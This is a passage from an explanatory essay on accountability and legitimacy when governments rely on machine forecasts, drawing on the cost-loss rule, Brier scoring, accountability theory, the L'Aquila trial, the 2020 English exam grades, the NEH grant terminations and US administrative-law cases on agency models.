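# Accountability and legitimacy when public decisions rely on machine forecasts

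## What does it mean for a public decision to rely on a machine forecast?

Governments base many decisions on what they expect to happen. A health ministry orders vaccine before the flu season, and a treasury bases its budget on the tax receipts it expects next year. For some of these decisions, officials now consult a machine forecast, which is a probability or quantity that a statistical or AI system produces for a future event. Weather services have used such forecasts for decades. Newer AI systems use the language models behind chatbots, and can give a probability for almost any question an official can phrase. On some tests they are nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters, though nobody can fully explain how they produce their forecasts.

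Relying on a machine forecast gives two old questions about government a new form. Accountability concerns who must explain and justify the decision, and to whom. Legitimacy concerns whether an authority has the right to make a binding decision based on such a forecast. The answers to both depend on what the machine contributed to the decision.

A forecast is a numerical claim about the future, such as a 30% chance that a region's hospitals will run out of beds in January. A classification sorts something that already exists, as when software marks an X-ray as showing pneumonia. A recommendation names an action, such as cancelling operations. An automated decision takes effect without any official deciding the case. Real systems often combine these. A dashboard that turns red when the chance of a bed shortage reaches 20% includes a recommendation, because somebody chose that threshold, and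 the right threshold depends on how bad a full hospital is compared with a cancelled operation. The label "high risk" on a person's file likewise includes both a forecast and a cut-off.

### Two kinds of machine forecaster

The machine forecaster is the whole system that produces the forecast: the model, its instructions, any search tools and any averaging of several runs. Older systems are mostly numerical. They learn from long series of data and repeatedly produce the same type of figure. England's National Health Service (NHS) has one for accident and emergency (A&E) departments. According to NHS England's *Accident and emergency admissions forecasting tool FDP product privacy notice*, the tool gives a daily forecast of emergency admissions for each age group, one to three weeks ahead. Its developers mainly used past admissions and added temperature records, since more people fall and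 break bones on icy days. Users can compare old forecasts with actual admissions to see how far off they were.

Weather forecasters get probabilities by running a model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. If heavy rain appears in 30% of the runs, the forecast probability of heavy rain is 30%.

A language-model forecaster usually researches a question before it gives a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 blog essay, describes the usual design. A general-purpose model runs inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to start helper agents. In the essay's example, a system from the company FutureSearch estimated how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites.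 After five minutes it gave 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Its explanation listed obstacles: more than 200 viruses cause colds, few people will keep using a daily nasal spray to prevent a mild illness, and the United States does not routinely count colds, so even a real fall would be hard to demonstrate. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the answer will not be known until 2040 and forecasters who read the same material can make the same mistake.

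That accompanying text is a stated rationale, an explanation that the system writes alongside its number, and it may not show what produced the number. A reader can check every obstacle on the list without learning why the forecast is 7% and not 12%. The forecaster is therefore opaque, meaning that the people who rely on it cannot inspect or understand how it gets from inputs to output. Large numerical models can be opaque too, but a long track record, meaning a scored history on questions with known outcomes, can help compensate for that. The A&E tool soon builds one because it makes a comparable forecast every day and each outcome is known within three weeks. By contrast, an official may ask a language model a question about a particular war or treaty only once.

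### What governments use now

The documented uses are mostly numerical forecasts. In December 2025 the UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* reported that 50 NHS organisations, with 170 active users a month, were using the A&E forecasting tool to plan shifts and bed space. An older case study, NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions*, describes managers moving resources to planned care when the tool forecasts a quiet spell, and reports that it is about twice as accurate as a baseline model. Weather is the other established field. *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the British foreign ministry and the Met Office, the national weather service, are to work together on AI forecasting that helps other countries prepare for extreme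 weather.

The US State Department had a programme that used AI to forecast mass killings of civilians, with the aim of preventing conflict. It has since ended the programme, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026).

There is little public evidence that language-model forecasts have been used in real public decisions. The AI tools that policy officials are known to use mostly do other work. Policy Atlas, built by the British innovation charity Nesta, has had 40 users at the UK health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes it as a tool for finding and summarising evidence on what other countries have tried. *Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme* (Male and Turner, 2026) reports that a supply-chain platform shared by several UK departments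 has informed major policy decisions, but it describes no forecasts. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the Cabinet Office's head of foresight imagined "Prediction Engines" that predict policy outcomes for ministers, as one of three scenarios for the following five years. Astral Codex Ten is enthusiastic about such forecasts but treats their use in government as something to hope for.

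Officials may rely on machine forecasts more than the record shows. The UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify the output of AI tools (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). US federal agencies must report their uses of AI, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*). These are the bodies with the most obvious interest in geopolitical forecasts. There are also rumours of unrecorded use. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch repeats the allegation that the US administration took its tariff formula from a chatbot, but concedes that nobody can prove it.

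### From question to decision

In a hypothetical case, a regional health authority fears that an epidemic wave will overfill its hospitals in January. It can free beds and staff by cancelling the month's planned operations, at a cost of 2 million. If it does nothing and the wave comes, the loss is 10 million.

Someone first has to write a question whose answer can be checked. "Will January be bad?" is too vague, so they might ask "Will the authority's hospitals have more patients than staffed beds on at least three days between 5 January and 1 February?" Changing "three days" to "one day" would raise the probability, even though nothing about the epidemic has changed. Next, someone chooses the machine forecaster and its version, which internal data it may see, and how many runs to average. An analyst then turns the output into a briefing. "30%" and "unlikely" are both fair descriptions of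 the same result, but people in a meeting will react to them differently. If one run out of ten gave 55%, the analyst also has to decide whether to mention it.

The briefing reaches the answerable official, the named person or office that must justify the decision whatever advice went into it. A standard rule from weather forecasting applies here. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain it with a cost *C* of taking precautions, a loss *L* that the precautions would avoid, and a probability *p* of the event. The expected loss from doing nothing is *p* × *L*. Precautions are worth taking when that exceeds *C*, which is the same as saying when

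*p* > *C*/*L*.

For the health authority, the threshold is 2/10, or 20%. At a forecast of 30%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 3 million, more than the 2 million lost by cancelling, so the authority should cancel. At 15%, the expected loss is 1.5 million, so the operations should go ahead.

This also gives a workable test of reliance. The authority relies on the forecast if it would have acted differently had the forecast been 15% instead of 30%. If the board had already decided to cancel and someone added the 30% to the minutes afterwards, the board did not rely on the forecast.

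The forecaster supplies only *p*. The authority has to decide how much weight to give a death in a crowded corridor and another two months of pain for someone waiting for a new hip. If it values the loss at 20 million, the threshold falls to 10%, and the same two forecasts now both favour cancelling. If instead the loss stays at 10 million but cancelling would prevent only half of it, the avoidable loss is 5 million, the threshold rises to 40%, and a forecast of 30% no longer justifies cancelling.

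Even the rule of minimising expected loss is a choice. An authority might care more about avoiding a ruinous winter than about its losses in an average one. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) works through an example with a rare hazard, precautions that cost a tenth of the loss, and 30 successive warning decisions. A user who wants to minimise the expected total loss should accept false alarms on 8% of the occasions when nothing happens, while a user who wants to minimise extreme losses should accept them on 23%. Both can use the same forecasting system, but the second should act on weaker warnings, and a forecaster cannot tell a public body which of these aims it ought to have.

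### How to tell whether the probabilities are any good

A single outcome cannot show that a forecast of 30% was wrong, since 30% allows for both outcomes. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts and a way to score them. The most common measure is the Brier score, named after the US Weather Bureau meteorologist who proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

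Say the health authority has four old forecasts on file:

| Forecast | Did the wave come? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | No (0) | 0.0225 |
| 30% | No (0) | 0.09 |
| 30% | Yes (1) | 0.49 |
| 80% | Yes (1) | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.6425, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of about 0.16. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. If it gave 30% on 40 occasions, the event should have followed on about 12 of them. If the event followed on 20, the forecaster's "30%" has meant 50% in practice. The cost-loss rule needs calibrated forecasts to work, but a calibrated forecast can still be useless. Where one January in ten brings a wave, a forecaster that repeats 10% every year is calibrated, yet an authority that acts only when the forecast reaches 20% would never act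 on it.

The Brier score detects that failure because it also rewards a forecaster for telling bad winters from good ones. But Palmer and Richardson point out that a rescaled version of the score equals the economic value of the forecasts averaged over users with every possible ratio of cost to loss, and the health authority has only one ratio. If a forecaster gives 15% when the true chance is 25%, the expected penalty in the Brier score is only 0.01, yet the authority leaves the operations in place when it should have cancelled them. If the forecast is 60% when the true chance is 90%, the penalty is nine times as large, but the decision stays the same because both figures are far above the threshold. A public body that buys a forecaster on its overall score should therefore also check how the forecaster performs near the probabilities at which the body's own decisions change.

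### Accountability and legitimacy

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens gave it a narrower meaning that can be checked. He defined it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an auditor can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

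Transparency falls short of accountability for the same reason. The health authority could publish every forecast it receives and still not be held to account if no particular body has the job of examining them and asking why operations went ahead at 25%.

Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum, and the authority could face all of them over one January. Politicians and the press will ask whether it protected patients. A court will ask whether it acted lawfully, and an auditor will ask whether it wasted 2 million. Doctors may have to answer to their professional bodies, and patients' groups will want to know whose operations it cancelled. Each forum applies its own standard, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

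The forums in turn face the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding out who contributed what. For example, NHS England's data scientists developed the A&E tool with a private company, Faculty. Another company, Palantir, processes data for the platform that hosts the tool, and local managers act on the results. The forecasting software cannot itself be one of the actors, because in Bovens's scheme an actor is a person or an organisation, and software cannot owe anyone a justification or face consequences for a bad one. The people involved need to justify how they worded the question and what value they put on the losses, as well as the final decision.

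Legitimacy is the right of an authority to make a binding decision. Political scientists often divide its sources into three, which Schmidt and Wood (2019) define in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them. Output legitimacy comes from policies that work. Process legitimacy, which they call "throughput", comes from the quality of the process between input and output, including whether decision-makers are accountable and the procedure is transparent, inclusive and open. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that governments' use of algorithms challenges all three.

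A good machine forecaster mainly helps with output, since patients are better off if the authority cancels operations in the right Januaries. It is harder to say whether accuracy can make up for a process that nobody can follow. Many scholars assume that good results can compensate for a lack of participation, or that participation can compensate for poor results. Schmidt and Wood hold that process is different, because a good procedure cannot make up for bad results but a bad one can cast doubt on good results. On their view, a strong track record would not by itself make it legitimate to defer to an opaque forecaster.

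Perceived legitimacy, people's belief that the authority has the right to decide, can differ from actual legitimacy. Patients might accept the cancellations because computers seem neutral, even if the board never discussed the trade-offs. They might also reject a decision that the authority had the right to make.

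## Who answers when the decision turns out badly?

Suppose the health authority gets a forecast with a 15% chance of a wave, lets January's operations go ahead, and the wave comes anyway. Patients die waiting for beds. Several people and companies contributed to that decision, and each answers to someone different.

| Who | Answers to | What can happen to them | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health minister | Parliament, press, voters | Resignation, lost election | Depends on politics more than on fault |
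| Director who signs | Courts, auditors, employer | A court cancels the decision; dismissal | Personal liability is rare |
| Analyst who writes the briefing | Employer, professional body | Discipline, lost professional standing | Many analysts belong to no such body |
| Vendor of the forecaster | The authority, under contract | Refund, damages, lost contract | Caps on liability |
| Developer of the underlying model | The vendor, sometimes regulators | Claims under contract or product law | Usually no contract with the authority |

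A court that reviews the decision will mostly ask whether it was lawful, and it can cancel an unlawful decision without punishing anybody. Making an official pay personally is much harder. In English law, for example, misfeasance in public office requires bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. A minister, however, can lose their job without having done anything wrong.

A vendor could promise a maximum Brier score over a year of forecasts, or notice before it changes the model version, and the authority could sue if it broke the promise. But no vendor can sensibly guarantee that an event with a 15% forecast won't happen. The developer of the underlying model is harder to hold liable, since it typically sells the vendor access on terms that disclaim accuracy. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a directive that makes manufacturers of defective software, including AI, liable for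 deaths and injuries without proof of fault. The directive does not count information as a product, though, so a court would have to decide whether a badly calibrated 15% forecast is defective software or just wrong information.

### Why blame can miss its target

Bovens took the problem of many hands from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who set it out in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In this case, the analyst worded the question, the vendor chose how many runs to average and the board set the threshold. Each can truthfully say that their part alone did not cause the deaths. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions. Blaming whoever is at the top can punish people for things they could not have known. Blaming the whole organisation treats the clerk who objected the same as the manager who overruled him.

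Thompson argues that a person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. Anyone whose act or omission contributed to the harm is responsible, unless they acted under compulsion or through ignorance that was not their fault. This seems right as ethics, but it only works in practice if somebody can find out who did what, such as who decided to leave the one run at 55% out of the briefing.

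The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We hold people responsible for a machine when they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns follows rules that no programmer wrote, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that blaming them would be unfair, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm the machines do. A language-model forecaster fits his description quite well, because its developer wrote no rules for making forecasts about hospital beds.

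Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), replied that such a gap would result from human choices about how to assign responsibility, rather than follow inevitably from the machine's complexity. People who choose to use something unpredictable can answer for that choice, as a dog's owner answers for its bites. The reply is even stronger for forecasts, because a person must act on a forecast before any operations are cancelled. Matthias's point still holds in one case: a careful director may rely on a well-tested forecaster and get a terrible result through nobody's fault. But accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't require fault. The director still has to explain the decision, and the state can compensate the families whether or not anyone deserves blame.

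People can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They take the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

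The best objection to applying this to government is that a director's position differs from a pilot's. The crew of Flight 447 had less than five minutes, while a health authority has weeks, a staff, and the power to ignore the forecast. Its director also took a job that consists partly of answering for other people's work. The objection is good when the director really has the time and the power, but it fails if head office expects her to follow the dashboard and she would have to argue for an hour to depart from it.

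### A bad outcome does not show a bad forecast

If an authority gets a calibrated forecast of 15% every January for 20 years, and correctly lets the operations go ahead each time, it has a 96% chance of at least one disastrous winter. A forum that sacks the director whenever a wave comes will almost certainly sack one who made no mistake.

Judging directors by results will also change how they behave. A disaster may end a director's career, while a needless cancellation brings some angry letters, so directors will protect themselves by cancelling even when the risk is far below the 20% threshold. At a forecast of 10%, cancelling means spending 2 million to avoid an expected loss of 1 million, and it leaves patients in pain for another month.

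People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to participants and varied only the outcome. Participants rated the same decision as worse when the patient died, even though the doctor had known the same things in both versions.

A fair forum therefore has to judge the decision on what the authority knew or ought to have found out at the time. For example, if the authority never asked whether the forecaster had been tested on epidemics, it has a poor excuse in saying that nobody told it the forecaster hadn't been.

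The outcome still carries some information, and how much depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the forecaster is faulty, so that events it rates at 2% really happen 20% of the time. If one of those events happens, that chance rises to about 53%. If the fault instead made events rated at 30% happen 60% of the time, one such event would raise the chance only to about 18%. A disaster after a 2% forecast is a good reason to open an inquiry, but not to prejudge it.

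### The L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009, a long series of small tremors frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a local technician predicted a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas. On 31 March, Italy's Civil Protection Department brought leading experts to the city to discuss the risk. Before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

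In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In his written reasons, he faulted them for assessing the risk superficially and for reassuring the public. Relatives testified that their families used to go outdoors after a tremor but stayed inside that night because of what the experts had said. Many scientists abroad protested that Italy was punishing seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake, which Billi expressly denied.

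An appeal court acquitted all six scientists in November 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths but cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed the result a year later. In an intercepted phone call, De Bernardinis's superior, Guido Bertolaso, had described the meeting as a media operation to calm people down. A court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial.

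A swarm of tremors raises the chance of a large earthquake but normally leaves it low, and unlikely events sometimes happen, so the earthquake did not prove the scientists wrong. De Bernardinis's mistake was to describe a low chance as no danger, and people relied on that when deciding where to sleep. An official who reported a machine forecast of 2% as "there is no risk" would be making the same mistake and could not blame the forecaster. The first verdict, which took two years to correct, also shows how easily a court can fail to separate the people who estimate a risk from the person who announces it.

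### England's exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its summer exams. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual asked teachers for a grade and a ranking for each pupil. For most classes, it then set aside the teachers' grades and used a statistical model to fit the ranking to the school's past results, adjusted for how well that year's pupils had done in earlier exams. A brilliant pupil at a school that rarely got top grades was therefore unlikely to get one. For very small classes, which are more common in private schools, Ofqual used the teachers' grades, which tended to be generous.

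On 13 August pupils learned that the model had lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades their teachers had submitted. After four days of protests, Ofqual and Williamson gave every pupil the teacher's grade, or the model's if that was higher.

Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the top civil servant at the education department, would leave because the prime minister, Boris Johnson, wanted new leadership there. Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their grades. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, stayed until the end of the year. Williamson kept his job until a reshuffle in September 2021.

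The algorithm did roughly what the minister's direction required, so it had not mutated. The direction was to prevent grade inflation, which meant lowering a great many grades. No one could check the algorithm's predictions for individual pupils, because the exams never took place. Taylor told MPs that the basic mistake was to believe the public would accept such a system at all. Ministers and the regulator shared that misjudgement about policy. Two officials bore the heaviest consequences, which looks a lot like Elish's crumple zone, except that Collier did have real control over the model. It seems unfair that the minister who chose the model's aim kept his post.

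### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship. The case concerns classification rather than prediction, but it let a court consider officials who blame an AI system for their decision, and a signatory who had not really made the decision.

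In May 2026 the federal judge Colleen McMahon described, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, how officials had chosen which grants to terminate. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office. Neither had any experience of awarding grants. Fox pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), with a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters altogether. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and a project on Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a project on veterans in West Texas. Fox copied the explanations into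 the lists he used to choose grants for termination, and the government could not name one case where he had rejected a yes from ChatGPT and spared the grant.

By law, the NEH's chair had authority over the grants. The acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He could see that some of the explanations made no sense, and he wrote to Fox that such projects should keep their money, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the agency.

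McDonald later testified that he had made the final decisions, but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. McMahon took this as a sign that McDonald had exercised no real authority, and called his name on the letters a "fig leaf".

She ruled against the government on three grounds. The terminations violated the First Amendment because they punished grantees for viewpoints and for a perceived link to the Biden administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose which grants to end. DOGE also had no power under any statute to end the grants. She expressly left undecided the plaintiffs' separate claim under the Administrative Procedure Act that the terminations were arbitrary and capricious, although some press reports say she accepted it. Recent Supreme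 Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear that claim, and winning it would have gained the plaintiffs nothing further.

The government also argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon compared this to lawyers blaming a chatbot for invented citations they had filed. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so for constitutional purposes the classifications were the government's own. The judgment's reasoning is close to Johnson's reply to Matthias. If the judgment stands, an American agency that adopts a machine's output as a basis for official action can't escape a constitutional claim by blaming the machine.

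The judgment may not stand, because the government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The appeal court is considering the equal-protection question, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page by the advocacy group Constitutional Accountability Center. The judgment cancelled the terminations and barred the government from repeating them on similar grounds, but it awarded no damages and imposed no penalty on Fox, Cavanaugh or McDonald personally.

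The reasoning about adopted output would easily apply to a forecast. If a health authority cancels operations because a machine gave 30%, relying on that number is the authority's own act. The ruling on statutory power might apply too. If the law gives a decision to a regional board, and a central office makes the board follow whatever the dashboard shows, the wrong body may be deciding. But forecasts are harder to check. Anyone who read the Albany description could see that ChatGPT's answer was silly, but a director can't check a forecast's number in the same way by reading its stated rationale.

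### Is it enough to name someone?

One response is to name the person responsible in advance. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, propose five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The accountability principle requires a specific person to answer for each decision to which a language model contributed, and that person cannot pass the responsibility to the model. Nicholas Macpherson, then head of the UK Treasury, made a similar recommendation in 2013. After reviewing the government's analytical models, he recommended a senior responsible owner for every model on which important decisions depend.

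Naming the person responsible for a decision lets Parliament and the press know whom to summon, and a person who expects to be summoned has a reason to ask questions beforehand. It also prevents the common outcome in which an inquiry finds that everyone involved only passed on the figures.

But the NEH letters had a name on them. McDonald understood the humanities well enough to spot bad explanations but lacked the power to act on them. The health authority's director has the opposite problem, because she can refuse to follow the forecast but cannot tell from her position whether it is any good. Fourie and colleagues partly anticipate this by arguing that accountability requires control and rigour to be in place first. Control includes choosing tools deliberately and still being able to do the institution's work without them. Rigour means checking the model's output against original sources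 and testing it with human expertise.

Their test of rigour suits the research and drafting they mainly have in mind. An official who reads in a model's output that Denmark cut its hospital waiting lists can look up the Danish figures. The director has no original source in which to look up the probability that a wave will overfill these hospitals in January, but she can ask how often events that the forecaster gave about a 20% chance have happened, whether the separate runs gave similar results, and what an independent human forecaster thinks. She can also work out how wrong the forecast would have to be to change her decision. An error of slightly more than five percentage points is enough if the forecast is 15%, but if it is 2%, the true risk would have to be more than ten times the forecast.

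The director can do all this without understanding how the model works. Ministers have long relied on epidemiologists and economists whose equations they could not follow, and they are still expected to choose advisers sensibly. So it is fair to hold her responsible for asking those questions, for the threshold and for what she tells the public, but not to hold her solely responsible for the number itself. The analyst should answer for the wording of the question and for an honest briefing, and the vendor for the forecaster's performance over many questions. This again divides responsibility among several parties, but if the authority writes down their tasks beforehand, an inquiry will at least know where to start.

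The arrangement works much less well for a question with no comparable track record, such as whether a particular government will fall by June. The director may have almost nothing to check except a persuasive explanation and some agreement between runs of the same model. She can treat the figure as one opinion among several, or choose a policy that makes sense whether the probability is 10% or 40%. If her superiors require her to act on the figure anyway, they, not she, should have to justify it.

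## What must a US agency explain when it relies on a forecast?

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 is the main US law on how federal agencies make decisions. Suppose the federal health department wants every hospital to keep a tenth of its beds free next January, because a language-model forecaster gives a 30% chance of an epidemic wave that would overfill hospitals. To make this a binding rule, the APA normally requires the department to publish a proposal, invite public comments, consider them, and explain the final rule. A hospital that would lose income from the empty beds can then ask a federal court to cancel the rule.

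The court must cancel the rule if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained those words in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The Court named four errors that would normally make a rule arbitrary:

| Error | How the health department might make it |
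|---|---|
| Relying on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider | It sets the reserve at a tenth to avoid bad headlines before an election |
| Entirely failing to consider an important aspect of the problem | It never asks what happens to patients whose operations the empty beds delay |
| Giving an explanation that runs counter to the evidence | It calls the wave "likely" when its forecast is 30% |
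| Giving an explanation too implausible to be a difference of view or a product of expertise | It claims that the empty beds will stop people catching the disease |

*State Farm* was about a prediction. The federal highway safety agency had planned to require either airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. When most carmakers chose belts that people could detach, the agency decided it could no longer predict much of a safety gain and dropped the whole requirement. All nine justices found this arbitrary because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. The Court accepted that agencies often have to decide under uncertainty, but said an agency that cites uncertainty as its reason must explain why the uncertainty supports its choice.

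An agency must also defend a rule with the reasons it gave at the time. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) that a court may judge an agency's action only on those reasons, which must be clear enough that the court need not guess at them. If the health department justified its rule with a forecast of 30%, its lawyers can't defend the rule in court with a better forecaster's 45%. To rely on the new forecast, the department would have to decide again.

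Agencies often lose these cases. *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026) cites an average loss rate of 46% for challenged decisions across the main studies up to 2022. Agencies have responded by writing very long explanations, but Moffa's earlier research found no significant link between the length of an explanation and a rule's survival in court. Explaining the particular step that critics attack matters more.

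### Computer models before AI

Courts have reviewed agencies' use of computer forecasts for decades. An early case is *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had required new coal power plants to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide they would otherwise emit, but as little as 70% if they burned low-sulphur coal. The Sierra Club wanted every new plant to remove at least 90%.

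The EPA defended the weaker rule with an economic model that forecast emissions for 1995, about fifteen years ahead. The model predicted a national total of about 20.6 million tons under either rule, but it also predicted that the stricter rule would cost half a billion dollars more a year. These results depended on the assumption that electricity companies minimise their costs, and so would keep dirty old plants running longer if new ones became more expensive to build and run.

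The court was wary of such models, noting that they are open to manipulation and that a small change in a key assumption can change the results drastically. It still allowed the EPA to use one, provided that the agency explained its assumptions and method, answered each objection, and showed a rational connection between the inputs and its conclusions. The EPA had published its assumptions, invited comments on them and changed some in response. When the Sierra Club objected that the model assumed oil prices that were too low and too much growth in nuclear power, the EPA ran it again with the group's preferred assumptions. This time the stricter rule did reduce emissions, by 100,000 tons, at an extra cost of $1.8 billion. The EPA decided that the reduction wasn't worth the cost, and the court upheld the rule the EPA had chosen.

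The court listed three "safety valves" for using sophisticated models. The agency must expose the assumptions and data to public comment and consider the replies, it must admit uncertainties, and responsibility for the policy must remain "with the agency rather than the computer". In the second run of the model, for example, the computer estimated the tons of pollution avoided and the cost, but the EPA had to say whether the reduction was worth the money.

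### How long may a truck driver drive?

The EPA won because it had explained its model. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007), the same court dealt with an agency that had not explained its model. The agency, which limits truck drivers' hours, raised the daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11 in 2003. It also let drivers restart their weekly count of hours after 34 hours off, which could add 17 hours to a seven-day week. The D.C. Circuit struck down that rule in 2004 because the agency had ignored drivers' health. The judges also criticised the agency's crash model, which treated ten hours of driving as no more tiring than ten hours of rest.

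In 2005 the agency issued almost the same rule with a revised model. The model estimated how tired drivers would be under simulated work schedules, calculated how many crashes would result, and put a dollar value on them. The revision added an estimate of how crash risk grows with each hour of driving. To get it, the agency commissioned a study that used a database of more than 50,000 truck accidents. For each hour of driving, the study gave the percentage of fatal truck crashes in which the driver was fatigued. It was under 1% in the first hour, 4.4% in the tenth, 9.6% in the eleventh, and 25% in the thirteenth hour and later combined.

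The agency fitted a smooth curve to these percentages and placed the 25% at hour 17 instead of hour 13. Moving that high point later flattened the curve before it, so the eleventh hour came out only 30% riskier than the tenth, although the risk had more than doubled in the crash data. The agency then divided every hour's figure by the average for the first 11 hours. With these numbers, an 11-hour limit was more cost-effective in the model than a 10-hour one.

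Nobody outside the agency could comment on the method, because the agency revealed it only in the final rule. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. The court held that the agency had broken the APA's rules on public comment, since the model was central to the agency's case for the rule. The agency argued that the public knew it would have to add the effect of long hours of driving to the model, but the judges replied that nobody could have known how it would do so.

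A challenger must also show that the secrecy caused harm, by indicating what it would have said if it had known. Public Citizen easily did so by showing that placing the 25% at hour 13 would have brought the estimate for hour 11 close to the original data.

The court also found the rule arbitrary because the agency had never explained why it chose hour 17, why it divided by that average, or why the model left out the fatigue that builds up over a longer working week. The agency's lawyer said at the hearing and in a later letter that it chose hour 17 because crashes after the twelfth hour had happened, on average, about 17 hours into the drive. That may well be a good reason, but the court, citing *Chenery*, refused to consider it because the agency hadn't given it when it made the rule. The judges expressly took no view on whether the statistical method was valid.

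They cancelled the 11-hour limit and the 34-hour restart. The drivers' association separately challenged other parts of the rule, including a ban on driving once 14 hours have passed since starting work, but those parts survived.

The agency reissued the rule in 2008 with more explanation. After another lawsuit, it made a new rule in 2011 that kept the 11-hour driving limit but let drivers use the restart only once a week. In *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2013), the D.C. Circuit upheld nearly all of the new rule and said the remaining disputes were technical points best left to the agency. The duty to explain had forced the agency to set out its reasoning and probably helped produce a slightly safer rule, but it didn't give the court a say in how long truck drivers should drive.

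### How far do courts trust an agency's predictions?

Courts defer much more to an agency that has been open about a prediction's weaknesses. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's forecast that permanently buried nuclear waste would never leak. The Commission had told its licensing boards to assume this for every new reactor. An appeals court had found the assumption arbitrary because the Commission admitted that water might enter the burial site and carry radioactive material out.

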